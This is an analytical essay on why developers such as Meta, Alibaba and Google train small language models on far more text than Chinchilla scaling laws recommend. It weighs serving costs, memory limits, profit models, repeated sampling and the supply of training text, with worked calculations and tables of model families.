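Training Llama 3 8B on extra text improved it but used training computation inefficiently. Meta noted that larger models can match its small ones with less training computation. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 33 billion parameters trained on only 660 billion tokens would reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the computation.

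A shortage of text would have mattered more for the 405-billion-parameter flagship than for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model at 15 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.037, while doubling the text would lower it by 0.007. For the flagship, the corresponding figures are 0.009 and 0.007. Without more text, the developer would still have had a much better way to improve on the small model, which was to make it slightly larger, but would have lost one of two almost equally good ways to improve the flagship.

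The formula gives the same 0.007 for both models because it assumes that the benefit of text doesn't depend on model size. That assumption is doubtful at extreme ratios of text to model size. None of the curves that Sardana and colleagues fitted matched the long runs of their 150-million-parameter model well, and they concluded that the formula was not flexible enough to describe very small and larger models together. Videau and colleagues got very different answers once they let model size and the amount of text interact. Measurements on small models don't show whether a large model would gain more or less than a small one from an extra trillion tokens.

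A developer's willingness to train a small model on 15 trillion tokens does not show that a frontier developer would want all of them for its largest model. Training on one token takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for Llama 3 8B and fifty times as much for the flagship Llama 3 model. Even if every token helped Llama 3 8B a little, the low-quality text could be worth the compute for the small model but not for the flagship.

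## How serving costs favour small models trained for longer

A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference, or running the finished model, every time someone uses it. A smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so each request costs less. With enough requests, the savings can repay a training run that looks wasteful under the Chinchilla law, because that law counts only training computation. This explanation is the main rival to the view that developers overtrained small models because text was plentiful. Sardana and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this tradeoff, and they point out that Meta's first LLaMA paper, from 2023, already cited the low running cost of small models as the inspiration for the series.

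### The cheapest model over a lifetime

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues turned the problem round: they fixed the loss and looked for the cheapest way to train a model that reaches it and then serve that model to users. Write I for the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers. At 6N FLOP per training token and 2N per inference token, the total is

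6ND + 2NI

Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger. Both terms grow, so the cost rises by 1% of the whole total. If it trains on 1% more tokens instead, only the training term grows. At the cheapest combination, a FLOP spent either way must lower the loss equally, which gives

1 + I/(3D) = (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β)

The fraction I/(3D) is inference computation divided by training computation, so the left side is the lifetime computation as a multiple of the training computation. The right side is the benefit of 1% more parameters divided by the benefit of 1% more tokens. If nobody uses the model, I is zero, the two benefits are equal, and the condition is the ordinary Chinchilla one. If serving takes as much computation as training, an extra 1% of parameters has to help twice as much as an extra 1% of tokens, because it adds twice as much computation. The developer meets this condition by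 training a smaller model for longer.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The paper's formula gives 7 billion parameters as the best size.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
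| Training computation (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Inference on 2 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model saves 17% overall, and its savings in use offset its extra training after about 0.6 trillion tokens. A developer that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use does best to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. The saving is small when little use is expected. For 7-billion-parameter quality and 200 billion tokens of use, it is 2.6%.

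These savings are probably too high, because they rest on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, which overstate how much tokens late in training improve a model. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 1.8 trillion training tokens to match the larger one, and would cost 6% more over its lifetime instead of 17% less. The best choice would be a model with about 9.7 billion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion tokens, which would save 6%. In the larger example, the saving drops from 28% to about 11%. Overtraining can therefore still save money, but a model must be used more to justify the same amount of it.

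### How much use would justify Llama 3 8B?

With N = 8 billion and D = 15 trillion, the same condition can be solved for the number of lifetime inference tokens at which Llama 3 8B would have been the cheapest model of its quality.

| Constants | Benefit of parameters (αA/N^α) | Benefit of text (βB/D^β) | Ratio | Lifetime inference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.059 | 0.0235 | 2.5 | 69 trillion |
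| Original, unrounded | 0.060 | 0.0206 | 2.9 | 87 trillion |
| Fitted by Sardana and colleagues to their own runs | 0.100 | 0.0229 | 4.4 | about 150 trillion |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.060 | 0.0116 | 5.2 | 190 trillion |

The required use is higher in the lower rows because adding text has less effect there relative to adding parameters. All four figures are extrapolations well beyond the experiments behind them, so they are best read as roughly a hundred trillion.

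Is that a plausible amount of use for one small model? Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* offers a yardstick. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Llama 3 8B would have needed two to five years of OpenAI's entire output at that rate. (Altman's figure leaves out the prompts, which also take computation, so the comparison is a little harsh.)

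But Llama 3 8B could have been a sensible choice even if it didn't minimize total compute. The next table compares three models that would all reach the same loss under the refitted law. The first takes the least compute to train, and the second takes the least compute for training and inference combined if people use the model for 36 trillion tokens. The last three columns give this combined compute in units of 10²³ FLOP.

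| Model | Training tokens | After 5 trillion tokens of use | After 36 trillion | After 190 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion parameters | 0.66 trillion | 4.6 | 25 | 127 |
| 10.3 billion | 5.3 trillion | 4.3 | 11 | 42 |
| 8 billion (Llama 3 8B) | 15 trillion | 8.0 | 13 | 38 |

Llama 3 8B becomes cheaper overall than the 33-billion-parameter model after about 12 trillion tokens of use, which is plausible for a popular model. Serving costs therefore readily explain why Meta would overtrain, but they explain the last 10 trillion training tokens less well. Unless Meta expected enormous use, a slightly larger model trained on a third of the text would have been cheaper.

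### Counting dollars

Counting FLOP understates the cost of inference, though. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the processor spends most of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. Sardana and colleagues therefore also compared costs in dollars, using 2023 rental prices for Nvidia's A100 processors. They assumed that processors run at 50% of their peak speed when training a model or reading prompts, but at only 1% when writing answers.

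The cheapest way to match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model over 17.5 billion requests, or about 5 trillion tokens, is to train a model with 8.58 billion parameters on 12.1 trillion tokens. Its lifetime cost is $4.5 million, compared with $10.8 million for the Chinchilla-style model. It is close to Llama 3 8B in both size and training data, and OpenAI reached that number of requests in about two months.

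On these assumptions, an average token of use costs about 13 times as much as an estimate based on FLOP alone. The 69 to 190 trillion tokens that Llama 3 8B seemed to need fall to roughly 5 to 15 trillion. This result depends heavily on the assumption of 1%, which suits a service that handles a few requests at a time. A busy service can process many requests together and use its hardware better. At 10%, the required use rises to between 45 and 130 trillion tokens.

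### Who pays for the use of an open model?

The formula leaves out who pays to run the model. Meta gives Llama 3 8B away, so most people who run it pay for their own processors. A company minimising only its own costs would count only the requests it served itself.

That may still have been a large number. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta's ratio of inference to training computation was "probably much higher" than most companies', because so many people use its apps. But he was talking about a fleet of processors that also ranks videos and news feeds, and he didn't say how much work the 8-billion-parameter model would do. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, drawing on material from Meta, suggested that the extra tokens made sense because inference mattered so much to Meta and "the community". Zuckerberg didn't address this in his reply. There is no public count of the tokens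 that Llama 3 8B has processed.

If Meta cared about everyone's costs, for instance because a model that is cheap to run attracts more developers, the formula should use the total across all users. This seems a reasonable guess about a company that releases open models, but it makes the calculation about strategy rather than costs. It also makes I very hard to predict. The method requires a developer to know the lifetime use before training starts, and Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, call it impractical for that reason.

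Meta also didn't need a precise forecast of how much people would use the small model, because the extra training was cheap. At the rental prices that Sardana and colleagues used, training an 8-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens costs about $130,000, and the whole run costs about $1.9 million. A company training a 405-billion-parameter flagship at the same time could spend that much with only a vague expectation that people would use the small model.

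### Memory and speed

Bian and colleagues argue that developers choose a model size that fits the memory of the device it will run on, rather than trading size against training tokens. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so Llama 3 8B takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on a 40-gigabyte processor with room to spare. The 33-billion-parameter model in the comparison above would take 66 gigabytes and wouldn't fit without compression.

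Zuckerberg gave similar reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wanted models that could run on smart glasses, which have little room for hardware, and he thought 8 billion parameters was too many for some uses. He hoped for models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, or even 500 million, which could do simple jobs such as working out what a user wants before a larger model answers.

Once memory has fixed the model's size, the developer can't choose the 10-billion-parameter alternative, however few FLOP it would need, and can decide only how long to train. Bian and colleagues write the problem as minimising the loss under upper limits on parameters, training tokens and response time. Since more text always lowers the loss in their formula, the answer is to train on as many tokens as the token limit allows. This accounts for the last 10 trillion tokens of Llama 3 8B much better than the lifetime-cost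 formula does. The token count then depends on whatever sets the limit, which could be the computing schedule or the amount of text the company had.

Speed is another, less reliable reason to train small models for longer. Small models usually answer faster, and Sardana and colleagues note that this could win them more users than a larger model of equal quality. But speed also depends on a model's shape. Bian and colleagues found that models with the same number of parameters can differ in response time by a factor of up to 3.5, and that MiniCPM-1B, with about a billion parameters, was slower than a model with 14 billion. A model's layers must run one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a wide, shallow one of the same size. A developer who mainly wants fast answers can therefore gain some speed by changing the model's shape, without any extra training text.

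### Models of profit

The lifetime-cost formula takes the quality of the model and the amount of use as given. In reality a better or cheaper model attracts more use. Villalobos and colleagues sketched a model of a developer that maximises its profit:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

P is the price of a token of inference, in units where a FLOP costs 1. The number of tokens sold depends on quality and price:

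I = I₀ × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^(−r) × P^(−h)

The term in brackets is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The exponent r sets how strongly demand responds to quality, and h sets how strongly it responds to price. The developer has a fixed amount of computation to divide between training and inference.

| r | h | Most profitable training policy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Close to the Chinchilla ratio |
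| 7 | 2 | About 5 times the ratio |
| 10 | 2.4 | Rises with the budget, to about 100 times the ratio at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Without the limit on computation, a seller facing this kind of demand charges a fixed multiple of its cost per token, and its income after serving costs varies as N^(1 − h). Halving the size of the model at equal quality doubles that income if h is 2 but raises it by only 7% if h is 1.1, so a developer has little reason to make its model cheap to run when customers barely react to price.

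According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, overtraining by up to 100 times might make sense, depending on how demand responds to performance. The figure is uncertain because the researchers chose values of r and h that seemed reasonable, rather than estimating them from sales. They set r to 7 or more because with a lower value a developer couldn't increase its profit by training with more computation. They tried values of h above 1 because people spend less on most goods when the price goes up. For frontier models, they settled on overtraining by 5 times as a reasonable guess.

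The extreme case is hard to reconcile with what developers did. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training at 100 times the usual ratio takes about 130 trillion tokens. Meta's flagship model, which had a somewhat smaller budget, used 15.6 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues note that models near the frontier are generally less overtrained than small ones. They attribute this to the high cost of overtraining them, but a lack of 130 trillion good tokens would have had the same effect.

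A more recent model comes to the opposite conclusion about overtraining. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, also have a developer that sells tokens for profit, but they measure quality differently:

quality = min(a × N^α, b × D^β)

One analysis uses a formula in which only the scarcer of text and parameters limits a model's performance. Text beyond what the model's size calls for adds nothing, so the most profitable model is never overtrained, whatever the demand. This formula was chosen to keep the mathematics manageable, although the same analysis finds that text and parameters can partly replace each other under the Chinchilla law. Small models do keep improving, slowly, far past the usual ratio of text to parameters, so the formula is a poor guide to overtraining. It does show that overtraining pays only to the extent that text can replace parameters,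 and that the motive weakens as replacement gets harder.

### Why the largest models shrank after GPT-4

Serving costs also affected frontier models. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. The companies don't publish these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price: OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 but $10 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second, about twice the top speed of GPT-4 Turbo. He says his GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Even with an error that large, the estimates reverse the earlier trend, in which the largest models grew about ten thousandfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

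The first reason he gives is the surge in demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, inference became a large part of what companies spent on a model, so training a smaller model on more tokens became more economical. Companies could then increase training computation without making the model bigger, as Meta did between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They probably also used distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI classes distillation with overtraining as a way to use more computation in training and less in inference.

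Some of Erdil's other reasons why models shrank have little to do with the number of users. Before Chinchilla, developers followed an older scaling law that called for much larger models and less text, so part of the shrinkage was a correction. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, which makes fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Developers had also begun to train on text that other models had written at considerable expense, which let them put more computation into each training token instead of into a larger model.

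Erdil expected models to stop shrinking because the change of scaling law could happen only once, demand would probably not jump so suddenly again, and very small models have limited abilities. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

A shortage of text isn't among his reasons, and by itself it would have favoured larger models. A company with spare computation but no more text can still improve its model by adding parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, although at much greater cost. Companies made their models smaller instead, which suggests that running costs mattered more to them at the time than getting the most from limited text.

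But serving costs can also worsen a shortage of text. Training computation is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so if serving costs limit N, developers can make a run larger only by increasing D. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 83 trillion tokens at 200 billion parameters, but 9 trillion at 1.8 trillion parameters (treating both models as dense, which GPT-4 reportedly wasn't). A collection of text that would have been ample for the larger model could be far too small for the smaller one. If Erdil is right about serving costs, developers had more use for additional text after GPT-4.

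### Many attempts at each question

So far, the saving has come from answering each request once with a smaller model. Roberts and colleagues add another reason to favour small models, which is that the computation they save can be used for extra attempts at each request. They call their result a train-to-test scaling law because it covers the choice of model size, training tokens and number of attempts together.

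Let C_inf be the computation available for inference, measured per token of answer. One attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token, so the number of attempts is

k = C_inf / (2N)

With a fixed compute budget for serving, halving a model's size doubles k, the number of attempts it can make at a problem. If each attempt independently has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 65% of the time. The best model is small enough to make many attempts but good enough for them to be worth making, and at a fixed training budget such a model has a high ratio of training tokens to parameters.

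They modelled this in two ways. One adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla formula, so that loss falls with more attempts as well as more parameters and text. The other predicts accuracy directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. They fitted both to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and tested the models on four existing benchmarks and four sets of questions generated by other models. Both approaches put the best ratio far above 20 tokens per parameter.

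To test the law, the researchers fitted it to 85 models with more ordinary ratios of training tokens to parameters, then used it to predict the results of 21 overtrained models. The version based on loss was off by 2.8% and the version based on accuracy by 8.4%, both somewhat too optimistic. When models were compared directly with the same training budget (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same inference budget, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million. The smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with about 21 for the larger one, and the inference budget allowed it 27 attempts rather than roughly two.

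On some of the other tasks, both models nearly always failed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the better model scored 0.14% and the other 0.07%. The advantage also depends on having a way to pick out the right answer among the attempts, which is realistic for a computer program that can be tested but much less so for an essay. Roberts and colleagues also extend the law to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times their largest training budget.

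Still, their argument removes one weakness of the lifetime-cost formula. The developer doesn't have to forecast the total number of requests, because the budget applies to each answer. Even a model with few users could be worth overtraining if those users want many attempts at hard problems. This argument can't have been a major consideration for Llama 3 8B, since the law appeared two years later, but it gives developers of newer small models another reason to train them for longer.

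### The assumption about text

All of these models give developers a reason to train on more tokens, but none includes the cost of obtaining the text. Sardana and colleagues count only the 6N FLOP needed to train on each additional token. They state that they assume developers are "data rich" but "compute constrained", and contrast this with research on training when text is limited. Villalobos and colleagues also ignore the cost of gathering text, although some of their most profitable policies would use up 100 trillion tokens before reaching a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP. Hao and Merrill also treat training data as free, with limited supply as a separate case that the model's user has to choose.

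There is some support for the assumption about computation. When Meta released Llama 3 8B, Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company was thinking about distilling smaller models, but that its processors were "pegged" training the flagship. The formulas take the assumption about text as given, so it isn't evidence for that assumption that they succeed in explaining overtraining.

The formulas undermine the claim that a developer short of text would not train a small model on so much of it. Cheaper inference, limited memory and repeated attempts are reasons to do so whether or not the developer has enough text for its flagship model, although that doesn't show that Meta or anyone else was short of text. Treating text as free is also about right when a company has already collected it for a larger model, provided that training a small model on it leaves it just as useful for the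 large one.

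## Why small and large models can use the same text

Training doesn't use up text, so a company short of text doesn't need to save it for its largest model. The company can train the next model on the same files and pay only for the computation. Meta prepared one corpus of about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3 family, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

(There could be exceptions, such as a licence that charges for each model a developer trains. They probably didn't matter for Llama 3, since Meta reported using only publicly available sources.)

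### What the small models cost Meta

What Meta did have to spend on the small models was computation. The approximation C ≈ 6ND gives the amounts.

| Model | Training tokens | Training computation (FLOP) | Share of the flagship's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
| 405 billion (flagship) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

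If Meta had skipped both small models and had no more text, it could have used the saved computation only to make the flagship larger, at about 480 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. By the refitted Chinchilla law, that would have lowered the flagship's loss by about 0.0025. Skipping only the 8-billion-parameter model would have lowered it by 0.0003. Doubling the flagship's text, by comparison, would have lowered it by 0.007. So even if Meta badly wanted more text for its flagship, it would have given up very little by training the small models.

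Even these figures may overstate how much computation the smaller models took from the flagship. Meta trained the flagship on a cluster with an Ethernet-based network and the smaller models on clusters with Nvidia's InfiniBand. Combining different clusters for a single run is hard, so some of that computation may not have been available to the flagship.

Meta also used small models to choose the flagship's training text. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture of web pages, code and other sources, and used the results to predict how a large model would perform on that mixture. It tested small specialised datasets by taking a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and training it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. These tests don't explain why Meta trained the small model it released for so long, but a developer short of good text has at least as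 much reason to run them as any other developer.

### How far the observation should move a belief

Meta heavily overtrained its small models. This is evidence about whether its flagship had enough text only if the overtraining was more likely in one case than in the other.

Take a reader who starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Suppose that a company with enough text for its flagship would overtrain its small models with probability 0.90, and that a company short of text would do so with probability 0.85. These numbers are made up for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability that the flagship had enough text becomes

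(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The reader's estimate rises from 50% to about 51%, because the ratio of the two likelihoods is only 1.06. For the estimate to reach 75%, the ratio would have to be 3, which would mean that only 30% of companies short of text overtrain their small models. It's hard to see why the other 70% would hold back, when the run costs 2% as much as the flagship's and produces a model that is cheap to serve.

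The observation could even be weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. A company without enough text for its flagship model gains less from putting more computation into that model, so it may have more computation left for small ones. If that effect swaps the two probabilities, the reader's estimate ends up at 49%.

Looking at more developers doesn't help much either. Four independent cases with the same ratio would bring the reader's confidence to about 56%, but the real cases aren't independent, because developers read each other's reports and compete for the same users.

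A different hypothesis is that fewer than 5 trillion usable tokens existed in early 2024. If that were true, Meta could have reached 15 trillion only by repeating everything at least three times or by including a great deal of useless text. A reader might give a 15-trillion-token corpus a probability of 0.02 under this hypothesis and 0.90 if usable text was more abundant. An even chance that the hypothesis is true would then drop to about 2%. Provided that most of the tokens were distinct, Llama 3 8B does refute this hypothesis, but only because of the size of its corpus. A 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus would have refuted it just as well.

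At least one developer, Google DeepMind, described text as limited and overtrained small models anyway. *Gemma 2* (2024) says that two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, were trained by distillation to "simulate training beyond the number of available tokens". It puts their training text at more than 50 times the compute-optimal amount, though another figure in the same report implies 40 times for the smaller model. The remark about available tokens shouldn't carry too much weight, because Google evidently had more text that it could have used. It trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family on 13 trillion.

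### Token counts within a model family

Overtraining alone does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, but the way the number of training tokens varies with model size within one developer's family might distinguish them better. If a developer has far more text than its flagship needs, and small models keep improving, it could train the small ones on several times as many tokens as the flagship with little extra computing. If its collection of text sets the limit, all sizes should be trained on about the same number of tokens. If computing time sets the limit, small models might be trained on fewer.

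The next table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of seven families. The numbers for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 come from Epoch AI's data on open models, and the rest come from the developers' reports.

| Family | Smaller model (parameters) | Tokens (trillion) | Larger model (parameters) | Tokens (trillion) | Smaller model's computation, as a share of the larger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
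| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 | 70 billion | 2 | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 | 405 billion | 15.6 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | up to 18 | 72 billion | up to 18 | 45% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36 | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 36 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2 | 27 billion | 13 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 | 27 billion | 14 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 12 | 72 billion | 7 | 1% |

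In four of the seven families, the small and large models were trained on about the same amount of text. Llama 3's corpus was close to the 16.55 trillion tokens that Meta's own scaling law recommended for the flagship. The equal counts fit two explanations. The more natural one is that Meta collected what the flagship needed and then reused it for the smaller models, but Meta may instead have collected all the good text it could and found that this was nearly enough for the flagship.

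Alibaba's Qwen3 is a more extreme case. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all eight models went through the same three stages of pretraining. The models trained first on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text with more science, code and machine-written material, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. Alibaba added trillions of tokens to the corpus by using one of its earlier models to extract text from PDF files, and trillions more by using other earlier models to write textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

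A company that goes to this much trouble presumably had less high-quality text available than it wanted, yet it trained a model with only 600 million parameters on the whole corpus. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that developers reserve text that is hard to get for their large models.

But Qwen3 is also some evidence that text was plentiful. Its 36 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 300 billion active parameters, even at 120 tokens per active parameter, which is a high guess for the best ratio for a sparse model. Alibaba's largest model had 22 billion active parameters, so the amount of text was probably not what kept it small, unless much of the machine-written text would have been of little use to a bigger model.

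The seven smaller Qwen3 models together took nearly three times as much computation as the largest, and the 32-billion-parameter dense model alone took about 1.5 times as much. Meta's 2% therefore doesn't apply to every developer. Alibaba says it offers so many sizes because different applications need them, which is a commercial reason unrelated to how much text it had.

Google, by contrast, trained its smaller Gemma models on fewer tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 14 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model, 12 trillion for the 12-billion model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion model and 2 trillion for the 1-billion model. A lack of text can't be the reason, since Google had much more text that it chose not to use on the smallest model. Training that model on all 14 trillion tokens would have raised its computation from 0.5% to 3.7% of what the largest model took.

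A computing budget might determine how many tokens a small model is trained on. Google used 512 chips to train the smallest Gemma 3 model, 2,048 of the same type for the next, which has 4 billion parameters, and 6,144 chips of other types, either faster or older, for each of the two largest. The 4-billion-parameter model needed eight times the computation of the smallest and had four times the chips, so its training would have taken about twice as long if both runs were equally efficient. Google appears to give its smallest models less time and hardware, and to set their token counts accordingly.

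Distillation could also account for the lower counts, because it helps a model learn more from each token but takes more compute per token. *Gemma 2* reports a test in which distillation raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7, with 500 billion tokens of training. But the larger model, or teacher, has to process the text too. With a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a 9-billion-parameter student, each token takes about 54 billion FLOP for the student (6 per parameter) and another 54 billion for the teacher (2 per parameter). With the same teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, each token would take 5.5 times as much compute as in ordinary training, unless Google had saved the teacher's predictions from an earlier run.

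The mixtures differ as well. Gemma 3's token counts include images, but its smallest model has no component for reading them, so its 2 trillion tokens can't just be a scaled-down sample of the larger models' data. Google may also have thought that the gains from training on more tokens weren't worth it. The Gemma 2 researchers wrote that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the previous best by less than 1 or 2%.

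One could argue that the Gemma token counts are weak evidence about frontier models, because the largest Gemma model has 27 billion parameters and Google's frontier models belong to a separate family, Gemini. The counts show that the supply of text did not limit Google's smallest models, but few people would have suspected that it did.

Qwen2 is the most informative family because its developers explained their choice of training data. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they filtered their collection down to 7 trillion tokens, then tried a looser quality threshold that yielded 12 trillion. A model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. They used the larger set only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and trained the dense models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the more strictly filtered set.

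One of their reasons was the amount of compute required. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on the additional 5 trillion tokens would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 60 times as much as the smallest model's entire training run.

Alibaba trained its smallest model on 12 trillion tokens but didn't think 5 trillion of them were worth using for its flagship. Someone who knew only the smallest model's token count would have wrongly concluded that all 12 trillion were usable for the flagship, which is the same inference as the one from Llama 3 8B. This is only one documented case, and Yang and colleagues don't specify the size of the model in their comparison, so a larger model might have gained more from the looser set.

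Text that clearly helps a small model can be almost useless to a large one. When Meta added the practice problems from two mathematics tests at the end of pretraining, its 8-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, but its flagship model hardly improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this to the flagship's stronger reasoning, which meant it didn't need such examples.

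Alibaba released Qwen2.5 about three months after Qwen2, with a dataset of up to 18 trillion tokens. In the spring of 2024, it was short of text already prepared to its own standard, and more work evidently produced more of it. Qwen2 therefore doesn't show that the world was running out of text.

### Why Llama 4 is not a clean comparison

Meta also appears to have trained the smaller model in its April 2025 Llama 4 family on more text. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's description of the models, lists about 40 trillion tokens for Scout, which has 109 billion total parameters, and about 22 trillion for Maverick, which has 400 billion. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the same counts, but they also come from Meta's description, so they aren't independent confirmation.

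Processor time is a better check on the token counts. Both models use 17 billion parameters on each token, so their training computation should be roughly proportional to their token counts. Scout had 1.8 times as many tokens and took 2.1 times as many processor-hours (5.0 million compared with 2.38 million), which is close enough to make the counts credible. The difference may come from Scout's training on very long documents, which take more computation per token.

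Scout and Maverick have equal active parameter counts, so training on an extra token takes about the same compute for either. Scout is smaller only in the memory it needs, so the explanation that small models take little compute to overtrain doesn't apply to it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training Maverick partly by distillation from Behemoth, an unfinished model with 288 billion active parameters, which may have reduced the number of tokens Maverick needed. The token counts also include images and video, and the two models may have been trained on different mixtures of data.

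Meta put its overall training mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens and used 22 trillion for Maverick, so a shortage of text was not what stopped that run. Scout's 40 trillion tokens could include some repetition, or the mixture could have been well above 30 trillion. But Maverick took only about 6% of the computation of the Llama 3 flagship. Behemoth is the model that could have run short of text, and Meta's announcement doesn't give a separate token count for it.

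### Nesov's puzzle

The forum writer Vladimir Nesov observed in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* that the small models developers had described publicly were not trained on much more text than compute-optimal ones, although this would have taken little compute. Even a developer with no more new text could have trained them for longer by repeating the text it had.

Repetition would have been affordable, at least for the smallest models. Nesov's example is a model with 1 billion parameters that goes through Llama 3's roughly 16 trillion tokens 60 times, which is about as many passes as small experiments suggest could still help. The run would take

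6 × 10⁹ × (60 × 16 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 15% of the flagship's computation. His other example, a 9-billion-parameter model with 60 passes through 100 trillion tokens, takes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than eight times the flagship's computation, although he notes that one of the largest clusters of 2024 could have done it in three months.

Developers with plenty of text could have used more of it, and developers short of text could have repeated what they had, so something besides the supply of text must have helped determine how many tokens small models were trained on.

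Low returns probably explain much of this. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, no amount of further text would lower the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 16 trillion tokens by more than 0.031. Doubling its parameters would lower the loss by 0.076, and a single pass with the larger model would take a thirtieth of the computation of Nesov's 60 passes. The formula is unreliable this far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, but it also treats repeated text as new, which makes repetition look more useful than it is. Only a developer that can't make the model larger, for instance because it has to fit on a phone, would have much reason to repeat the text that many times.

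Training also takes time, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Training steps must run one after another, and Meta's flagship used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its training. With batches of that size, one pass through 16 trillion tokens takes a million steps, or about 12 days at one step per second. Sixty passes would take almost two years. Larger batches cut the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much. Nesov concedes in a footnote that his 9-billion-parameter example would need an unreasonable batch size, and suggests that a different training method might avoid this problem.

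If low returns and long training times kept developers from training small models on more text, then the use of the same text for small and large models is weak evidence of a shortage. A developer's decision to stop at 15 trillion tokens also doesn't show that it had plenty of text left.

Qwen2's smallest model was already a partial exception when Nesov wrote. It was trained on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for the flagship, and its developers had found little benefit from the extra text. Token counts have since grown, reaching 36 trillion for the smallest Qwen3 model. But that model was trained on the same corpus as the largest Qwen3 model, and other models generated trillions of those tokens.

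## Distinct, repeated and machine-written tokens

When Meta reports training on 15 trillion tokens, it is counting every token the model processed, including any repeats. Most of Llama 3's tokens were probably distinct, because Meta removed duplicate pages, near-identical documents and frequently repeated lines. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes raising the share of mathematical text during the flagship model's training and the share of very good sources at the end. Developers usually do this by repeating the text they want more of. The corpus had about 15 trillion tokens and the flagship processed 15.6 trillion, which is too few to repeat the whole corpus but enough to repeat a small part of it many times.

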